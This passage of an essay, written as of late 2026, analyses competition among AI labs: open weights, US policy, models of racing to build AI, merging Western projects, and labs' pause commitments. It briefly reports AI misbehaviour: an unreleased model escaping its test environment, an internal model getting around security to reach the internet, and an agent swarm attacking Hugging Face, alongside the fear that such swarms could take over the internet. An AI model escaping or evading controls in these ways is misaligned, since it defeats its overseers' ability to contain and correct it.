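OpenAI and Google signed the letter despite their apparent interest in a crackdown, but signing required little of them because the letter doesn't commit anyone to release a model. Both companies still keep their best models closed.

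Critics said Anthropic was protecting its business. Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese open-model company 01.AI, wrote that the missing names were far more interesting than the signatures, The Next Web reported. Amodei replied in a statement that Anthropic published on 27 July, the day Moonshot released K3's weights. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition but wouldn't stop criminals.

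Amodei's greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for conquest or repression. He considered open weights irrelevant to that danger, because the worst model might be one that a government trained in secret for its army and police. He asked for three measures instead:

- The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and should crack down on smuggling.
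- It should act against distillation on an industrial scale.
- Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should have to pass safety tests before release. China would have to take part for this to be effective.

He agreed with the signers that open weights increase competition and give customers more control. He rejected their assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and wanted testing to determine whether it does.

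The first two measures would also hold back Anthropic's competitors, though that doesn't make the measures wrong. The third could affect open models much more than closed ones, even though it sounds neutral. A closed model might pass a test because its safeguards block dangerous requests, while the same model with public weights would fail because anyone could remove the safeguards. Alexander found Amodei's position ambiguous for a similar reason. Amodei supports open models without dangerous capabilities, but the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

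Artzi accused everyone involved of opportunism, saying they had kept the discussion shallow to avoid inconvenient complications. The July exchange partly supports this. The signers said little about a model too dangerous to release, and Amodei didn't say what an open model would have to do to pass his tests.

### What Washington did

Officials considered several restrictions in 2025, according to an Axios report that Lambert quotes. The Commerce Department could have put Chinese labs on its Entity List, effectively cutting off American access without a licence. The White House considered making companies that hosted Chinese models guarantee their security and accept liability for breaches. Officials who wanted less regulation blocked these plans.

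Zhou reports that by mid-October 2026 the government had neither put the labs on the Entity List over distillation nor banned their open models from the American market. The proposals in Congress were narrower. A House bill introduced on 1 October would stop federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software built on them. The Senate's defence bill would apply similar rules to the Pentagon, and would also cover models derived from Chinese ones by retraining or distillation. Neither bill had become law, but a company that sells to the government might avoid Chinese models in all its work to be safe.

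*Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported in August that the US government had exempted American open models from its voluntary safety review of new frontier models. If marginal risk were the concern, open models would need review more than closed ones, because a developer can withdraw a closed model after a mistake but can't withdraw released weights. The exemption makes more sense as industrial policy for a country worried about losing the market in open models to China.

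Anthropic acted against distillation without waiting for a law. In October it said that new safeguards had cut by 90 to 99% the amount of Claude's reasoning that outsiders could extract, and that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts. Zhou notes that Sacks thought such defences reduced the need for government intervention. They should also help show how much Chinese labs depended on copying. If the next Kimi model is as close to the frontier as K3.1 Pro was, distillation from Claude probably wasn't essential.

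## Whether more competitors make the race safer

Releasing weights and funding separate labs can both give the leading lab more rivals. OpenAI's founders hoped in 2015 that many developers of about equal strength would keep one another in check. Altman and Brockman still hold part of that view, writing in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power".

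More rivals could make a dictatorship less likely, but they could also raise the risk of a disastrous accident, because a lab that fears losing a race has a reason to skip safety work that would slow it down.

### Three teams in a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how competition reduces caution. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise it causes a disaster.

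A careless team can therefore beat a more skilful one. Carelessness decides the race if µ is small, but if µ is large, differences in skill usually outweigh anything a team could gain by dropping its precautions.

Enmity, written e, measures how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The team doesn't care who builds the AI if e is 0, but thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

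Enmity can come from motives other than greed. A charity that expects its rival to misuse AGI could have even more enmity than a company that might hate to lose a market. OpenAI was still a nonprofit when Musk wrote that a victory for DeepMind would be very bad news.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose there are n teams and each knows its own skill, x, but nobody else's. Each then chooses the safety level

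$$s(x) = \frac{x}{en - e + 1}$$

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1.

With three teams, e = 0.5 and µ = 1, the denominator is 1.5 − 0.5 + 1 = 2, so each team's safety level is half its skill. A team with a skill of 0.8 accepts a 60% chance of disaster if it wins. The most skilful team always wins, and the highest of three skills drawn at random between 0 and 1 averages 0.75. The winner's safety level therefore averages 0.375, and the chance of disaster is 62.5%.

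With five teams, the best one is more skilful on average (0.83), but the bottom of the fraction rises to 3, so every team takes fewer precautions for its level of skill. The chance of disaster rises to 72%. The paper's formulas give these results for the same enmity and the same µ:

| What each team knows | 2 teams | 3 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even its own | 0% | 33% | 60% |
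| Only its own skill | 56% | 63% | 72% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 53% | 67% |

Teams that know nothing are the safest. Armstrong and colleagues thought developers were close to this position in 2013, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

If every team knows everyone's skill, the danger depends on the gap, Δ, between the best two. The second team can win only by cutting its safety to more than Δ below the leader's. This isn't worth doing if the leader's safety level is Δ/e or lower, so the leader settles on Δ/e. With e = 0.5, a leader that is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of only 0.2, while a lead of 0.5 lets it be completely safe. The race is therefore more dangerous when it is close, and the leading labs of late 2026 are weeks or months apart.

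More teams don't always add danger, even in this model. If µ is 5 and each team knows only its own skill, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. In that case only unskilled teams cut corners on safety, and five teams are less likely than two to all be unskilled.

### What changes in later models

The 2013 model has a single winner, and the other teams earn nothing, though they may care who won. Real labs sell competing AI models at the same time, and a lab in second place can still earn billions of dollars. The 2013 model also assumes that every precaution slows a team down, but some safety work improves the product. For example, training GPT-3 to follow instructions better also made people prefer its answers.

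In this model, a team with no rivals would take every precaution and never cause a disaster, because it would have nobody to beat. That result follows from the model's assumptions. The model covers only accidents, so it can't be used to judge whether the owner of the only project would become a dictator.

Later researchers relaxed some of these assumptions. *To regulate or not* (2019) describes a race of many rounds in which safe teams spend more and move more slowly, and a setback hurts only the team that ignored safety. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), teams also share the market's benefits in each round in proportion to their speed.

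*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives the earnings in a game of this kind between two teams, each of which either always follows safety precautions or never does. Two safe teams earn 59 each. A team that ignores safety against a safe rival earns 121.6 if it avoids a setback, and the safe rival earns 5.4. Two teams that ignore safety earn 68 each if they avoid a setback.

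Each team's best choice depends on p, the chance that ignoring safety leads to a setback. If p is below 51.5%, a team does better by ignoring safety whatever the other team does, because 121.6 × (1 − p) is then more than 59. If p is above 92.1%, it always does better by prioritizing safety. Between those values, each team does best by doing whatever it expects the other to do, so one pair of teams could end up prioritizing safety while an identical pair ignores it.

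Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found the same pattern in a model where two firms earn profits throughout and can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of that knowledge. If the danger is low, both firms race at full speed. If it is high, they hold back without any government telling them to. At levels in between, either outcome can happen.

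In this model, holding back gets harder if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. The 2013 result that knowledge adds danger seems to contradict this because the teams in that model choose once and can't react to one another, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can punish a rival that speeds up. The newer result probably fits real labs better, since they make such choices repeatedly, and it is another reason to let outsiders see what labs have built.

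*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, each lab is more likely to win a commercial prize if it arrives early, but bears only part of the danger its speed creates.

| Labs | Share of compute spent on making models more capable | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
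|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common speed rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats it as the top of a range, so the differences between the rows matter more than the percentages themselves. Going from three labs to two lowers the chance of catastrophe by 22 percentage points, while a rule that binds all three lowers it by 69. If one lab slows down alone, the chance falls much less than under the rule, because its rivals slow down only partly. The model leaves out foreign competitors, who might not obey the rule.

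### One Western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (updated March 2025) weighs the case for merging American AGI work into a single project. Merging would end the race between American companies, though teams inside the project might still compete. Regulation could also slow the companies down without a merger. Forethought points out that competition can improve safety, because labs have a motive to examine one another's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

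The effect of pooling compute on a race with China is harder to predict. If it gave the United States a bigger lead, the country could pause at the most dangerous stage without falling behind. But a government that had merged its companies to beat China might find it politically difficult to pause then.

Forethought's main worry is that a single project would concentrate power. The project would have no domestic competitor with the skill and motive to expose its misconduct or find a hidden loyalty in its models. It would have less reason to sell its best systems, which would leave everyone else weaker by comparison. It would also probably work more closely with the government, because the president can pay closer attention to one project than to five.

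Rules could limit a single project's power, for example by requiring it to let many companies adapt and sell its models. Forethought doubts that such rules would last. A company with competitors has to keep serving customers well or lose them, but a very powerful project could ignore the rules.

Merging the labs could make theft of model weights less likely. If each of three labs has an independent 10% chance of losing its weights to thieves, the chance that at least one does is 27%. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and probably more help from the government. But thieves would try harder to steal from it, and a very large project might have as many people and buildings to protect as the separate labs did. Forethought thinks the government could instead require strong security from several companies.

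Forethought concludes that nobody can say with confidence whether merging AGI projects into one would be good or bad. Its best guess is that merging is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power. It also thinks that how well either arrangement is designed matters more than whether there is one project or several.

The paper argues that the industry need not end up with a single project. If AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, a second developer can enter, split the revenue and still cover its costs. The government could also limit a leader's advantage, for instance by requiring it to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one.

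### Another chance of one catastrophic system

One reader replied that Forethought had only partly covered an important argument against having several projects. The argument compares building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are safe and others are catastrophic. Each project adds another draw, and it takes only one catastrophic ball to cause a disaster.

If each project has an independent 5% chance of building a catastrophic system, the chance that at least one does is 14% with three projects and 23% with five. Merging three projects into one would make an accident more likely only if the merged project were almost three times as dangerous as each of the originals.

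This argument depends heavily on the projects' risks being independent. The leading labs use similar methods and hire one another's staff. If a method they all shared had a catastrophic flaw, three projects would fail together, and the chance of at least one failure would stay close to 5%. The argument should also count systems rather than projects, because a single project that trained ten models one after another would run the risk ten times.

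It also assumes that the safe systems couldn't contain a dangerous one. Brockman assumed the opposite in his reply to *Wired*. The evidence so far comes from weak systems. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face but did little economic damage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

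Even with these weaknesses, the argument shows why people disagree about merging. In the example, merging three projects lowers the chance of an accident by about 9 percentage points. Someone who thought a permanent dictatorship would be equally bad should favour merging unless it raised the chance of a dictatorship by more than that. If each project had only a 1% chance of building a catastrophic system, merging would lower the chance of an accident by only 2 points, and a small increase in the chance of a dictatorship would outweigh that. Forethought puts the overall risk from misaligned AI below 10%, which is lower than many researchers' estimates, and says it hasn't modelled the trade-off.

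### The number of projects and who owns them

Forethought assumes that merging the companies would require a lot of government involvement, so its comparison changes both the number of projects and how closely they are tied to the government. Either could change without the other. Two private labs could merge without the government gaining any control, and a government could pay for several competing projects, as it does with fighter aircraft.

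With more projects, there are more competitors who might rush, but also more who could expose one another's mistakes. Ownership matters too, because it determines who gives the orders and which losses they try to avoid. A race between two states could easily be worse than one between two companies, because each state might fear conquest while each company fears only losing customers.

Katzke and Futerman, who argue against a race between the United States and China, call the situation a trust dilemma. Each country would rather that both held back, and races only because it expects the other to. This is more hopeful than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would race whatever the other did. If the two countries could check on each other, neither would have a reason to race. Katzke and Futerman thought in 2024 that checking would be feasible because a superintelligence project would look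 very different from civilian AI. Such a difference seems less likely now that companies build the most capable models and sell them to ordinary customers.

Developers can also reduce enmity without merging, by giving one another a share of the winnings. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the 2013 model to one such arrangement, a promise to share extremely large profits. In the example with three teams that know only their own skill, reducing enmity from 0.5 to 0.25 lowers the chance of disaster from 62.5% to 50%, while merging two of the teams lowers it only to 56%.

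Another option is to merge only the most dangerous stage of the work. Forethought suggests a central project that does only pretraining and safety testing, while several companies adapt the models and sell them. Customers would still have a choice of suppliers, but the people running the central project would get access to every new model first.

### What the labs promised

OpenAI's 2018 charter committed it to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The charter's example of "close" was a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

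OpenAI decides for itself which projects qualify, and it hasn't stopped competing with any other developer. It came closest to joining a competitor in November 2023, when the directors who had dismissed Altman reportedly approached Anthropic about a merger, but no merger followed.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety policy that lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. OpenAI is being open about how competition affects safety promises, but the clause lets the most careless company influence everyone else's standards.

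Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, but in February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. A lab that pauses alone bears the whole burden of pausing and, on Gan's figures, achieves only part of the benefit. That makes Anthropic's decision understandable, but a promise to pause is of little use if the company withdraws it once competition makes pausing a major disadvantage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of AI risks, found limited evidence on how well voluntary safety measures work over the long term.

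Many of the labs' staff think no company can slow down alone. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow the whole frontier together. Sutskever, who had warned Musk about an AGI dictatorship nine years earlier, contributed a comment.

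On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the organisers cited the February decision and accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. By 24 November the Center had counted more than 1,000 signatories, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised Musk's xAI, a competitor of Anthropic.

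The accusation of inconsistency isn't decisive, because a lab can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still expect to lose by slowing down alone. The criticism of the February decision is stronger, because Anthropic had presented its promise to pause as something that set it apart. But calling one lab unsafe doesn't show that the others are safer. Some of the signers also want AI to develop faster, and they presumably disagree with the safety researchers about what Anthropic should do instead.

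### Six weeks and three days

Twelve days after the statement, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no security incident had prompted the delay. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from capability work to safety-related projects. Since training had been due to start in November, Anthropic may have decided on the delay before the statement appeared.

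*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project think the pretraining pause will have a tiny effect on the race. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives a median estimate that it will delay dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the delay.

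The two claims are compatible. Anthropic wanted time to protect its weights better and improve the model's alignment, and six weeks of that work could be valuable even if later models arrive almost on schedule. But the delay is poor evidence that one company can slow the race.

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to improve the next one. Lifland estimates that if the company did this throughout the takeoff, AI would fully automate AI research about two weeks later, and nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

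Amodei has proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would gain about four months. In September, Amodei had written that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger.

OpenAI slowed down too. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training when an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes a delay in September, after an internal model got around security measures to reach the internet, which may be part of the same episode. Both companies have acknowledged that they lose ground to competitors when they slow down, but they did it anyway, so competition doesn't rule out restraint, at least for short periods.

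### Rivals that copy caution, and speed

Amodei replies to critics of the race that Anthropic makes its competitors safer by competing with them, which he calls a race to the top. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he says, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this account in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and suspects that some recruits name the practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

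The public record gives some support to the idea that more competitors make the race safer. Anthropic published its first policy linking safeguards to dangerous capabilities in September 2023. OpenAI published a similar one that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to that of its employees. Within days, Altman said that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. OpenAI's own agreements with evaluators followed in November.

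A single project would have had no other lab to match, but competing labs also copy one another's speed. Google announced its own chatbot about ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared. When Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into its search engine in February 2023, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google: "I want people to know that we made them dance." OpenAI's founders had added a competitor to make AGI safer, but one early result was that Google moved faster.

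Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic draws others into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top, and that a company could set a good example from second place. The objection is fair, but a lab far behind the leaders might struggle to attract the recruits whose choices Amodei relies on, and it would know less about the newest dangers.

So far, labs have copied each other's policies and use of evaluators much more readily than delays. The White House accord that several of them signed in September likewise provides for audits but doesn't limit speed. In Gan's model, making three racing labs devote 25% of their compute to safety instead of 5% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%, even though the labs offset some of the added safety by going faster.

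A shared speed limit would do more, but companies that agree to hold back their products may break competition law. Constantin reports that Amodei wants the US government to exempt such agreements, and that European companies have nobody to ask for an exemption. Critics fear that leading companies would use an exemption to protect their profits from newcomers. That danger is real, so the government would have to set the limit or at least supervise it. In Gan's model, the number of labs no longer affects the risk once a common rule binds them all, though this is partly because Gan assumes that an extra lab working at the agreed pace adds no danger of its own.
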